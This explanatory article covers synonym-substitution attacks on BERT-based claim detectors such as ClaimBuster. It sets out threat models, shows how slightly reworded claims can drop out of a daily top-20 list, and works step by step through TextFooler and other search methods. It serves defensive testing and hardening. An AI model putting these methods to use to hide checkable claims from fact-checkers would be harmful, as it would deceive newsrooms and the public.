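# Synonym-substitution attacks on text classifiers, and adversarial training to protect public claim-detection services

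## What a public claim-detection service does, and the weakness its builders named

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. It learns to do this from texts that people have labelled, and it can be very accurate on similar texts. But swapping a few words for synonyms sometimes changes its answer, even though a human reader would say the meaning is the same. A synonym-substitution attack is a deliberate search for such swaps. One proposed defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training inputs to make the model err, then train it on the altered inputs with the correct labels.

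ClaimBuster, a free service from the University of Texas at Arlington, uses a classifier of this kind. Users submit a sentence and get back a check-worthiness score between 0 and 1, which rates how much the sentence deserves a fact-check. In 2020 ClaimBuster's builders, Meng, Devasier and colleagues, warned in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* that a public service like theirs might be open to manipulation, for example by synonym substitution.

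### Claim detection in the fact-checking pipeline

Claim detection picks out the sentences that make a factual claim worth checking, before anyone decides whether the claim is true. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017), which describes an earlier version of ClaimBuster, estimates that researching and writing a typical article about one claim takes about a day. The transcripts of the 21 primary debates before the 2016 US presidential election contain 30,737 sentences. ClaimBuster scored 1,260 of the candidates' sentences above 0.5, or about 60 per debate, which is few enough for a newsroom to read.

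ClaimBuster's monitor collects text from sources such as television captions and Twitter, and its detector scores each sentence. Only high-scoring sentences go further. A matcher looks for those claims in a store of published fact-checks, since politicians repeat themselves, and another component (unfinished in 2020) queries knowledge bases about claims that nobody has checked yet.

Most of ClaimBuster's users are journalists. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, sends fact-checkers a daily e-mail with the top claims that ClaimBuster finds on television and social media. Meng and colleagues say these e-mails have had some influence on which claims major news outlets check.

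How much harm a wrong score does is debatable. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of fact-checkers, treats claim detection as a relatively low-stakes step because many tools exist and a fact-checker can compare them. Other tools include ClaimRank (English and Arabic) and FactRank (Dutch), both listed in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024). But comparison only helps a newsroom that has a second tool, and only if that tool flags what the first one missed. One fact-checker in the interviews could no longer afford the premium features of the live-debate tools.

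Work on ClaimBuster began in December 2014. The first published model, from 2015, learned from 1,571 labelled sentences of presidential debates, and the 2017 model from 8,231. Both were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and the 2017 model used features such as words, parts of speech and types of name. Past-tense verbs and numbers were the most informative features. Hassan and colleagues compared ClaimBuster's scores with the choices of professionals in the 2016 primaries. Sentences that CNN had picked for checking averaged 0.433, clearly higher than the 0.258 average for the rest. Because the average for CNN's picks was below 0.5, a cut-off at 0.5 would have missed some of them.

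By 2020 the ClaimBuster team had moved to a neural network, and anyone could request a free key to its API, which lets other programs send ClaimBuster sentences. The team's own projects had called the API more than 47 million times by then. The heaviest user among them was ClaimPortal, the team's site for scoring tweets. The Duke Reporters' Lab had made more than 456,000 calls, only about 1% of the combined total, but it used them to produce a daily e-mail to fact-checkers.

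### From a sentence to a score

The 2020 model first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, fragments. It looks up each token in a table and retrieves a word vector, the list of numbers by which the model represents that word. In ClaimBuster's case the list has 768 numbers. Words that people use in similar surroundings tend to have similar vectors, so "cut" lies closer to "reduced" than to "giraffe". To each word vector the model adds another that encodes the token's position, because the next stage processes all tokens at once and would otherwise lose their order. (A third vector marks where the sentence ends and the padding begins.)

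The next stage is a transformer, a type of neural network that recomputes each token's vector based on the tokens around it. ClaimBuster uses BERT, a transformer from Google with about 110 million adjustable numbers, pre-trained on billions of tokens of English. BERT recomputes the vectors in each of its twelve layers. By the end, "cut" has a different vector in a sentence about taxes than in a sentence about a finger. An extra token is placed at the start of the sentence, and its final vector combines information from all the other tokens to represent the whole sentence.

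A last, small layer turns that sentence vector into two numbers, $z_0$ for "not check-worthy" and $z_1$ for "check-worthy". A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into a probability, and that probability is the check-worthiness score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. Meng and colleagues published scores for two example sentences. "The U.S. loses millions of lives each year to homicide" scored 0.9999, which means $z_1$ exceeded $z_0$ by about 9.2. "I really think you're overthinking the situation" scored about 0.00006, which means $z_1$ was about 9.7 below $z_0$. The older support vector machine gave the same sentences 0.60 and 0.22, a much smaller gap.

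The score measures how check-worthy a claim is, not whether it is true. The homicide claim is false by a wide margin, but it would be just as check-worthy if it were true. A score of 0.9999 is the model's probability for the sentence as worded, and it doesn't indicate how much that probability would change if one word changed.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a debate has 100 sentences, of which 30 are check-worthy according to human labels. A detector flags 25 sentences, and 20 of those are among the 30. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that deserved it, is 20/25 or 0.80. Its recall, the share of check-worthy sentences that it caught, is 20/30 or 0.67. F1 combines the two:

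$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{P \times R}{P + R}$$

In this example, F1 is 0.73. F1 is lower than the plain average of precision and recall when the two differ. A detector that flags all 100 sentences has perfect recall but a precision of 0.30, so its F1 is 0.46, while the plain average is 0.65.

If a claim detector has low recall, fact-checkers never see some of the claims they should have seen. If it has low precision, they waste time on remarks that do not matter. An attacker could try to cause either problem, by rewording a claim so that the detector misses it or by rewording unimportant remarks so that they crowd the list.

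On check-worthy sentences, precision rose from 0.72 with the 2017 model to 0.84 with the 2020 model, and recall rose from 0.67 to 0.83. BERT accounts for only part of that improvement, because the team had also cleaned up its data and reduced the sentence categories from three to two. A support vector machine retrained on the new data reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.72, so a fair part of the gain in precision came from the changes to the data.

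### What counts as check-worthy

All these figures take the human labels as correct. In the case of check-worthiness that is a large assumption.

Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) set out ClaimBuster's definitions in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, a collection of 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates. A check-worthy sentence makes a factual claim whose truth the general public would want to know, such as "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times." An unimportant factual sentence makes a claim that the public would not care to check, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister." Non-factual sentences, which include opinions, promises and many questions, make no factual claim. The 2020 model treats the last two groups as one.

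The coders, mostly students, first went through 40 training sentences, and the team mixed in sentences with known labels to check who was reliable. Even so, the best 101 coders got 5% of those test sentences wrong, most often by calling an unimportant fact check-worthy. Roughly a fifth of the sentences in the collection were skipped by at least one of these coders, as the instructions told them to do when unsure.

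Other teams use different criteria. In *MultiCW* (2026), a text is not worth checking if it is common knowledge, concerns an insignificant person or thing, or lacks public significance. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey, calls the judgement of what is worth checking subjective and notes that it can vary with the topic and the group of users. Some researchers prefer to avoid that judgement. *RAVE* (2025) describes a shift towards detecting verifiable claims, meaning any assertion that outside evidence could confirm or refute, regardless of its importance.

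A second source of disagreement is how researchers obtain labels. Several datasets count a sentence as check-worthy if a fact-checking organisation checked it. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, point out that FactCheck.org staff first ask the speaker for evidence and publish nothing if the evidence is good, so a check-worthy claim that holds up enters the data as not check-worthy. Organisations also choose different sentences to check. In one dataset built from nine fact-checking sources, all nine had picked the same sentence in only one case out of 880. Allein and Moens conclude that check-worthiness is too subjective for a model to detect objectively, and they recommend other filters.

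That conclusion seems too strong for a tool that only sets priorities, since an editor can use a rough ranking without agreeing with every item. But the disagreement is measurable. Meng and colleagues took the model they had trained on ClaimBuster's labels and ran it on a 2019 competition dataset whose labels came from FactCheck.org. It flagged about 1,240 sentences and caught 93 of the 136 that FactCheck.org had checked, so it found 68% of the check-worthy sentences, but its precision fell to 0.075. Part of the drop is because only 2% of the sentences in that test counted as check-worthy, against 29% in ClaimBuster's data. The rest is probably because ClaimBuster's labelers and FactCheck.org meant different things by "check-worthy".

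### Adversarial examples and synonym substitution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model err, although a person would still give it the same label. If an edit turns a claim into an opinion and the score falls, the model is correct. The definition is harder to apply to claim detection than to sorting news by subject, because the labels are vaguer. When trained coders hesitate over the original sentence, a changed score on the edited one is weak evidence of an error. People have a motive to make adversarial examples on platforms that use classifiers to reject or remove posts. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* describes authors who slightly modify a text to get it past the filter. ClaimBuster removes nothing, but a high score invites scrutiny, which some speakers would prefer to avoid.

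A synonym-substitution attack looks for adversarial examples by only replacing words in the text given to a classifier, called the target model. For each word that may change, the attacker has a synonym set, the list of permitted replacements including the word itself. For example, the invented sentence "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" has 24 versions if there are four options for "cut", three for "funding" and two for "city's". An imaginary detector might score the original 0.81 and "The mayor trimmed financing for the city's libraries" 0.38, moving the score from above 0.5 to below it. With ten replaceable words and five options each, there are nearly ten million versions, so attackers test only some of them. They send the target model one version at a time (each is a query) and use its output to choose the next swap.

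Such swaps can work because a synonym's word vector is close to the original's but not identical. The small difference passes through every layer of the network, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the output will stay the same. Any test of these swaps also has to deal with shifts in meaning. In the example, "trimmed" is milder than "cut", so a strict fact-checker might say that the claim has changed.

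### The 2020 warning

In the last four sentences of their paper's conclusion, ClaimBuster's builders say they would like to study another use of adversarial training, as a "defense against malicious adversaries". Because the public can reach ClaimBuster through its API, they write, the service "may be susceptible to exploitation" unless they make it more robust. As evidence they cite *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a 2019 paper by Di Jin and colleagues that introduced the attack program TextFooler and found that replacing certain words with synonyms can strongly influence a model's classification. They add that they are researching ways to combat similar weaknesses.

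Meng and colleagues warn of a weakness and plan to address it, but they report no attack on ClaimBuster, by themselves or by anyone else. The evidence they cite comes from other classifiers. Their inference that ClaimBuster is also vulnerable is still reasonable, since TextFooler worked against BERT and ClaimBuster is built on BERT.

The team used adversarial training on the 2020 model to stop a very large network from overfitting a small dataset. They added small disturbances to the word vectors during training, then measured the benefit on ordinary, unaltered sentences. They left for later work whether the same training also protects against someone who swaps words on purpose, so the paper's title is easy to misread. Meng, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) published a journal version under the same title. Its abstract adds an analysis of ClaimBuster's real-world deployment and mentions no defence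 against malicious users.

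## Deciding which attackers to defend against

ClaimBuster's builders warned of "malicious adversaries" and gave synonym substitution as an example of an attack that might work, but they did not say who the adversaries might be or what they would want. Anyone hardening a service has to be more specific, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another, and a figure for accuracy under attack means little unless the attacker is specified. The defender does this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, how much of the target model the attacker can see, how many queries the attacker can make, and which changes to the text are allowed.

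### Hiding a claim or flooding the list

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three goals of attacks on classifiers, which are to make the service unavailable to other people, to extract private information about the model or its training data, and to get wrong predictions that suit the attacker. Synonym substitution serves the third goal, and two kinds of wrong prediction from a claim detector are useful to attackers.

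A speechwriter can cause a false negative by rewording a checkable claim to lower its score. An attacker can also cause false positives by rewording trivial remarks to raise their scores.

Hiding seems the more likely aim, since it requires control of only one sentence. In *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, a report on a competition in attacking misinformation classifiers, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) expect malicious users to edit posts that a filter rejects and try again. With a public claim detector, a writer could do this editing before publishing anything. Flooding requires many sentences, which are easy to add on social media, where anyone can post, but hard to add in a televised debate, where only the candidates and moderators speak.

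### Why an attacker need not flip a label

Most research on these attacks counts an attack as successful when it changes the category the classifier assigns to a claim, for instance from "check-worthy" to "not check-worthy". But fact-checkers who receive a daily list of top claims see a ranking, which an attacker can change with much less effort.

Suppose a service scores 5,000 sentences in a day and e-mails the top 20 to newsrooms. A politician's claim comes 15th with a score of 0.97, and the sentence in 21st place scores 0.958. If the politician's staff had reworded the claim to score 0.955, it would have dropped out of the e-mail, although the model would still have rated it as very probably check-worthy.

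The difference in effort is clearer in the two numbers from which the model computes its score. The gap between them is

$$z_1 - z_0 = \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

which is 3.48 for a score of 0.97, 3.06 for 0.955 and zero for 0.5. To flip the label, the attacker has to remove the whole gap of 3.48. Removing 0.42, about an eighth of it, is enough to get off the list.

In practice the cutoff might be even higher. When Meng and colleagues scored 100 sentences from a January 2020 Democratic debate, their new model's scores clustered near 0 and 1. If the day's 20th-ranked sentence scored 0.999, a claim at 0.9995 would fall below the cutoff if its log-odds dropped by only about 0.7 from 7.6.

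The ranking makes flooding harder. A trivial remark that scores 0.30 needs its gap to rise by 0.85 to pass 0.5, but by about 4.0 to pass 0.96. An attacker can also hide a claim indirectly by pushing other sentences above it. Six sentences scoring over 0.97 would move the politician's claim from 15th to 21st without changing a word of it. Someone could use this to protect a speaker whose text they don't control.

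A standard test would miss the first of these attacks. In the competition that Przybyła and colleagues ran, an attack scored 1 for fooling the classifier if it changed the predicted category and 0 if it didn't, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.955 would have counted as a failed attack. A team that tests a ranking service should therefore record scores and ranks as well as labels.

### What the attacker can see

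The attacker with the most information has the model's weights, the numbers set by training. This attacker can run the model privately, without querying the service, and calculate how its output would change if each word vector moved slightly in any direction. The calculation shows which words matter most and which synonyms are likely to help. NIST calls this white-box access and notes that researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. It is a strong assumption about outsiders, but the service's own team has the weights and can always run this test.

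An attacker with score access sends texts to the service and reads the probability it returns for each. The invented sentence about the mayor who cut library funding scored 0.81. Replacing "funding" with "financing" might lower the score to 0.74, and replacing "cut" with "trimmed" might lower it to 0.52. Neither swap flips the label, but the attacker learns that "trimmed" lowers the score more and can keep that swap and try others.

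With label-only access, the attacker sees "check-worthy" for both of those swaps and can't tell that one of them nearly worked. The search is slower because the attacker gets no sign of progress until some combination succeeds. People without an API key are roughly in this position with ClaimBuster, since they can see which claims it posts on its Twitter account. They sometimes see more, because the team also publishes scores for presidential debates.

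A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target service. The attacker trains a similar model, finds swaps that fool it, and uses the altered text against the service. The attack can fail because swaps that fool the attacker's model may not fool the service's model.

Some evidence from a related task suggests that attacks designed on one model can work on another. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, attacked systems that check claims against sentences from Wikipedia. They chose their edits using their own verification model, which had a different design from the target's. Replacing important words in the evidence cut one target's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 50.7%, according to results compiled in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The replacements had to read naturally but could change the facts. Synonym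 swaps must also preserve meaning, so they would probably transfer less well.

### What published code and data give away

Meng and colleagues published their training code with instructions, the labelled sentences, and the main settings, including the learning rate and batch size. They ran each experiment on a single consumer graphics card. An outsider could therefore train a close copy of the 2020 model at little cost and attack it as often as they liked. The copy would not be exact, because training starts from partly random values and the deployed model may have changed since. NIST calls such partial knowledge gray-box.

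Withholding the code and data would not have stopped attackers from training a copy of the model, because anyone can use the API's answers as training labels. In 2019 a team from Copenhagen did this for legitimate reasons. They used ClaimBuster to label sentences from the Clinton–Trump debates, trained their own model on the labeled sentences, and came first in that year's CheckThat! competition. Secrecy would also have made it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses, so it seems better to publish the code and data and assume that attackers have a copy.

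### How many queries the attacker can afford

Some attack methods send several thousand queries to alter one text. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) consider this unrealistic for social media, where each query is a post and a platform would block an account that posted so often. They cite estimates that platforms allow 10 to 100 posts a day, and set their own main limit at 50 queries per text.

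That limit is too low for a free API. A user with a key can try wordings in private, and ClaimBuster's traffic is so heavy that a few thousand extra calls would not stand out unless the operator looked for them. (Limits on how fast users can send queries are a matter for operating the service.)

A budget per text can also be misleading when the same person attacks repeatedly. Przybyła and his co-authors describe an earlier program, XARELLO, that attacks one classifier many times, learns which changes tend to work, and then needs far fewer queries for each new text. They point out that this approach may fail if the operator updates the classifier often. A campaign that checks every speech for a year is more like a repeat attacker than like someone with a single sentence.

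### What the attacker may change

Liu and colleagues collected 53 published attacks on automated fact-checking and sorted them by what the attacker alters. The attacker alters or invents claims in 38 of them, evidence in 13, and both a claim and its evidence in two. They also sorted the attacks by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. Of the 38 attacks on claims, 22 edit characters or words and 16 generate whole sentences.

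All 53 attacks in the survey try to change the verdict on a claim or disrupt the search for evidence. None targets claim detection, and the survey leaves out attacks on text classifiers in general. It is still a useful list of what else an attacker could do to a sentence. Synonym substitution is a small part of that list. Going by the survey's descriptions, at least three of the 38 attacks on claims rely on synonyms. One replaces adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning.

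A defence built on synonym sets covers only the texts that an attacker can reach by swapping listed words. It doesn't cover misspellings. If someone types "fundnig", the model splits the unfamiliar word into fragments whose vectors may be far from the vector for "funding". Attackers can also replace letters with look-alikes, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case l. One team in the CheckThat! competition used only look-alikes. It came last on the automatic score, but human judges rated its texts highly for keeping the meaning. A service can undo many look-alikes before it scores a text. The problem hardly arises for televised speech, because the speaker doesn't type the captions.

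A synonym defence also doesn't cover attacks that add text. One attack in the survey appends "and true is true" to a claim three times. Liu and colleagues list it as especially disruptive to the fact-checking models in one benchmark, along with typos and sound-based misspellings, which a synonym defence doesn't cover either.

Paraphrase is harder to rule out, because a good paraphrase looks like ordinary writing. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion have a language model rephrase a text, then split the result into separate changes and test those. In their example, "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", a change that no list of one-word replacements contains. In an attack from the survey, researchers rewrote claims in a conversational style, which cut the share of relevant documents that one search component found from 90% to 72.2%. A model hardened against synonym substitution might also resist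 some paraphrases, but a defender would have to test that separately.

Some attackers manipulate the evidence instead of the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz distinguish camouflaging, where the attacker edits a source so that a fact-checking system no longer finds the relevant fact, from planting, where the attacker adds a false statement for the system to find. They cite a real case in which someone changed Wikipedia's description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". A claim detector reads only the sentence it scores, so neither tactic can change a check-worthiness score. Both could affect the later parts of a system like ClaimBuster, which search knowledge bases for an answer.

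NIST treats poisoned training data as a major class of attack, though the survey has no category for it. The attacker inserts or alters examples before the model learns from them. ClaimBuster is somewhat exposed because it invites the public to label sentences. As a safeguard, it accepts a label only when at least two coders who did well on the test sentences agree on it and no other such coder disagrees. Meng and colleagues counted 69 such coders among 581 users. An attacker would need at least two accounts that label well enough to qualify and then mislabel chosen sentences. Adversarial training would not repair the damage and could worsen it by teaching the model to give the same wrong label when synonyms are substituted.

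### A threat model for a free claim-detection API

The threat model below is for a service like ClaimBuster that gives out free keys and sends newsrooms a daily list of the top 20 claims. The limits on queries and word changes are judgement calls. The attacker can't change names or numbers, because that usually changes the claim, and annotators in the CheckThat! competition were told to treat a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. The attacker knows the defence, since a team that publishes its code will probably publish its defence too.

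| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who writes or edits the text before it appears, such as a speechwriter or a person posting online |
| Main aim | Keep a check-worthy claim out of the day's top 20 |
| Secondary aim | Push unimportant sentences into the top 20 |
| Success | The sentence crosses the top-20 cutoff; testers also record whether it crosses 0.5 |
| Access | Scores through a free key, and a copy trained on the published code and data |
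| Worst case to test | Full access to the weights, with the service's own team as the attacker |
| Knowledge of the defence | Complete, so the test includes adaptive attacks |
| Query budget per sentence | 5,000 with a key; 50, with labels only, for someone who can only post; no limit on the copy |
| Permitted changes | Swaps within the synonym sets, for at most one word in five; names, numbers and negations stay; a fact-checker would still read the same claim |
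| Needs other defences | Misspellings, look-alike letters, added phrases, paraphrases, manipulated evidence, poisoned labels |

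## Running a synonym-substitution attack as a test

A tester turns a threat model into a test by running an attack that fits it and counting the results. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four parts that a tester can change separately: a goal, such as a flipped label; a source of replacement words; constraints that reject unsuitable replacements; and a search method that decides which replacements to try. For a service that e-mails its top 20 claims, the goal would be a score below the day's cutoff instead of below 0.5, and the other parts could stay the same.

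TextFooler, the attack that ClaimBuster's builders had in mind in 2020, is a good one to run first. Its code is public, it needs access only to the classifier's scores, and many later papers use it for comparison.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler to begin with the words that most affect the target model's answer. The program deletes one word at a time, sends the shortened text to the model, and notes how far the probability of the correct label falls. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its correct label, $F_Y(X)$ the probability that the model gives to that label, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ the text without the word $w_i$. The importance of the word is

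$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If the deletion flips the label to another one, $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's probability:

$$I_{w_i} = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

With only two labels, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the importance of such a word is twice the drop.

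Take the earlier toy sentence, "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries", with its score of 0.81. Suppose the deletions give these scores:

| Deleted word | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| cut | 0.42 | 0.78 (0.39 doubled, because the label flips) |
| funding | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| libraries | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| mayor | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| city's | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| the, for, the | 0.80 each | 0.01 each |

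TextFooler then drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "for", because replacing them would spoil the grammar. It takes the remaining words in order of importance, starting with "cut", and looks up to 50 near neighbours of each in a table of word vectors. Researchers have adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms together. TextFooler measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

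Two filters shorten the list. One removes words that are a different part of speech, so the noun "reduction" can't replace the verb "cut". The other uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a vector, and removes any replacement that moves the sentence's vector too far. This second filter might remove "sliced".

TextFooler now queries the model once for each remaining replacement. Say that "slashed" gives a score of 0.84, "reduced" 0.77 and "trimmed" 0.52. None of these is below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "trimmed", which lowered the score most, and moves on to "funding". With "trimmed" in place, "money" gives 0.47 and "financing" 0.38. Both flip the label. When more than one replacement does this, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original, even if another gives a lower score. If that is "financing", the attack ends with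 "The mayor trimmed financing for the city's libraries".

The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the replacements. The search is greedy, so it takes the best available step each time and never revisits earlier steps. It also has no limit on the number of changed words. Here it changed two words out of eight, or 25%, which is more than the 20% allowed in the threat model for a claim-detection API. Under that limit the attack would have stopped at "trimmed", and the tester would have recorded a large drop in score but no flipped label.

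### What TextFooler did to BERT in 2019

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on 1,000 texts from each of several collections. On film reviews of about 20 words, the attack reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, it made 166 queries per review and changed 16.7% of the words, or about three. On news articles labelled as real or fake, which averaged 885 words, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. The attack made 4,403 queries per article and changed 11.7% of the words, or about a hundred.

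These figures can't be used to forecast how a claim detector would perform, because they come from other tasks and human judges later found that many of TextFooler's swaps did not preserve the meaning. The film reviews are still a better guide than the news articles, because they are closer in length to a sentence from a debate.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real news article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real. An average over both directions would hide this difference, so a team testing a claim detector should report separately how often an attack makes the detector miss a check-worthy claim and how often it makes the detector flag a trivial remark.

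The value of ranking the words depends on how many of them the attacker may change. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and kept the share of changed words the same, accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order, but they let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. On short film reviews, with stricter rules for synonyms, the random-order attack succeeded about as often as the ranked one (17.6% against 17.0%), and it used 12 queries instead of 29 because it didn't need to test deletions. With a limit of one word in five, ranking is probably worth the extra queries.

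### Where the paper and the code disagree

Anyone repeating the 2019 experiments has to decide how similar a replacement must be to the original word. The 2019 paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the same minimum as 0.5. The lower threshold allows looser synonyms and makes the attack easier.

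According to a comment in the code of TextAttack, a free package with ready-made versions of published attacks, the paper gives the value as 0.7, but the released program and some test results show 0.5. A tester who wants to reproduce the published results should therefore use 0.5. The evidence is a little less independent than it looks, because TextAttack and the paper that reports 0.5 have overlapping authors.

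TextAttack's version reveals other settings that affect the results:

- Nouns may replace verbs and the reverse, which explains one of the errors that Jin and colleagues list, "motorcycle" for "biking".
- The original program left out a division by π when it compared sentences. That slip made the check stricter than intended, so a nominal minimum of 0.5 works like 0.84.
- The program compares each new version with the previous one and not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up.
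- TextAttack skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. The sentence about the mayor has eight, so none of its replacements would face the check at all. A team that tests short claims should change this setting.

Another difference, which turns out to be harmless, is that the released program measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting it. A user who asked about this on GitHub was told that tests of both methods had shown no obvious difference. Yoo and colleagues also found similar success rates on short film reviews, 17.8% with the placeholder and 17.0% with deletion.

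### Where the synonyms come from

Dictionaries such as WordNet are the simplest source of synonyms, and a team can check their lists and remove bad entries before a test. But a word often has several senses, and an attack that works from a list usually can't identify which one the writer intended. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that the replacements often read strangely for this reason, and that the filters researchers add don't solve the problem very well.

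HowNet, another dictionary, labels words with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, give the example of "apple", whose sememes include "fruit" and "computer". Attacks that use HowNet let words replace each other if they share sememes, which yields more replacements than WordNet does. This rule is also looser. It can allow "pear" to replace "apple" because both are fruit, which would change the meaning of a claim about apple imports.

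Word vectors cover many more words than a dictionary, but ordinary ones are unreliable for finding synonyms because opposites appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly". TextFooler avoids most such cases by using counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Counter-fitted vectors still can't separate a word's different senses, because each word has only one vector. In one failure that Jin and colleagues report, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

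An attacker can hide a word and have a masked language model, such as BERT, use the rest of the sentence to predict what could fill the gap. The predictions usually fit the sentence but may change its meaning. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives the example of "I love this movie", where the model might replace "love" with "hate". To avoid this, the paper's attack gives BERT the original sentence together with the masked one, then removes predictions that are too far from the original word in counter-fitted vectors. On long film reviews, this attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed fewer words. Its replacements also read better. TextFooler turned "a portrait of grace" into "a spitting of grace", while the newer attack produced "a sketch of beauty".

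BERT-Attack (2020) and CLARE (2021) are the best-known attacks that use masked language models to suggest replacements. CLARE can also insert words and merge neighbouring ones, so a tester who wants only synonym swaps has to turn those edits off. A masked model's suggestions depend on the sentence, so a team can't draw up the synonym sets once, review them and reuse them after every retraining. A fixed, reviewed list seems better for a repeated test, with a masked model used occasionally to find swaps the list lacks.

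### How to search

TextFooler ranks the words once at the start and changes them in that order. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed order can miss a combination that works. For example, changing the three highest-ranked words may fail when changing only the first and third would succeed.

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), a 2019 attack, also fixes the order but takes the available synonyms into account. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the attack multiplies a word's importance by the largest drop in score that any of its replacements produces. In the toy sentence, "cut" gets 0.39 × 0.29, or about 0.11, because replacing it with "trimmed" lowers the score by 0.29. "Funding" gets 0.21 × 0.07, or about 0.015. "Libraries" affects the detector's score, but its product is zero if it has no permitted synonym.

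Beam search keeps several versions of the text at once and can change words in any order. With a width of eight, it tries every permitted swap in each of the eight best versions so far and keeps the eight best results. A genetic attack keeps a larger population, 60 versions in the tests by Yoo and colleagues. In each round it changes a randomly chosen word in every version, then combines pairs of versions, favouring those that lowered the score most. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population but combines each version with the best one found so far.

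Yoo and colleagues ran all of these against BERT on 500 short film reviews. The table gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries per review in brackets.

| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% (12) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0% (41) | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |
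| Beam search, width eight | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

With word vectors, the best search method beat the worst by less than five percentage points. Switching to HowNet raised every method's success rate by more than 30 points. The filters also differed between sources, so the synonyms don't account for all of that increase. A success rate therefore means little without the rules for substitutions. For example, TextFooler's ranking method succeeded on only 17.0% of the reviews with word vectors in this comparison, while the accuracy figures for similar reviews under Jin and colleagues' looser rules imply a success rate of 86.6%.

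The early comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack had this problem. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Jin and colleagues reported success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues applied TextFooler's rules to both searches on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's greedy search. The genetic search needed about 3,200 queries per review, and the greedy search 77.

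For single sentences, beam search looks like the best choice. Across the tests by Yoo and colleagues, particle swarm optimisation succeeded only slightly more often and needed about six times as many queries. The number of queries beam search needs grows with the square of the text's length, so Yoo and colleagues recommend a ranked greedy search for long texts. A claim detector scores one sentence at a time, and a few hundred queries are well within the 5,000 that the threat model allows a user with a key.

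The service's own team may not need a clever search at all. Take a 20-word sentence with ten replaceable words and four alternatives for each. A limit of one word in five allows only four changes, which reduces the nearly ten million possible versions to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\binom{10}{k}4^k = 40+720+7{,}680+53{,}760 = 62{,}200$$

Testing all 62,200 versions of one sentence takes too many queries for a user with an API key, but a team that runs the model on its own machine can do it, at least for a sample of sentences. If none of the versions scores below the cutoff, no attack within those rules can succeed on that sentence, whatever search method it uses.

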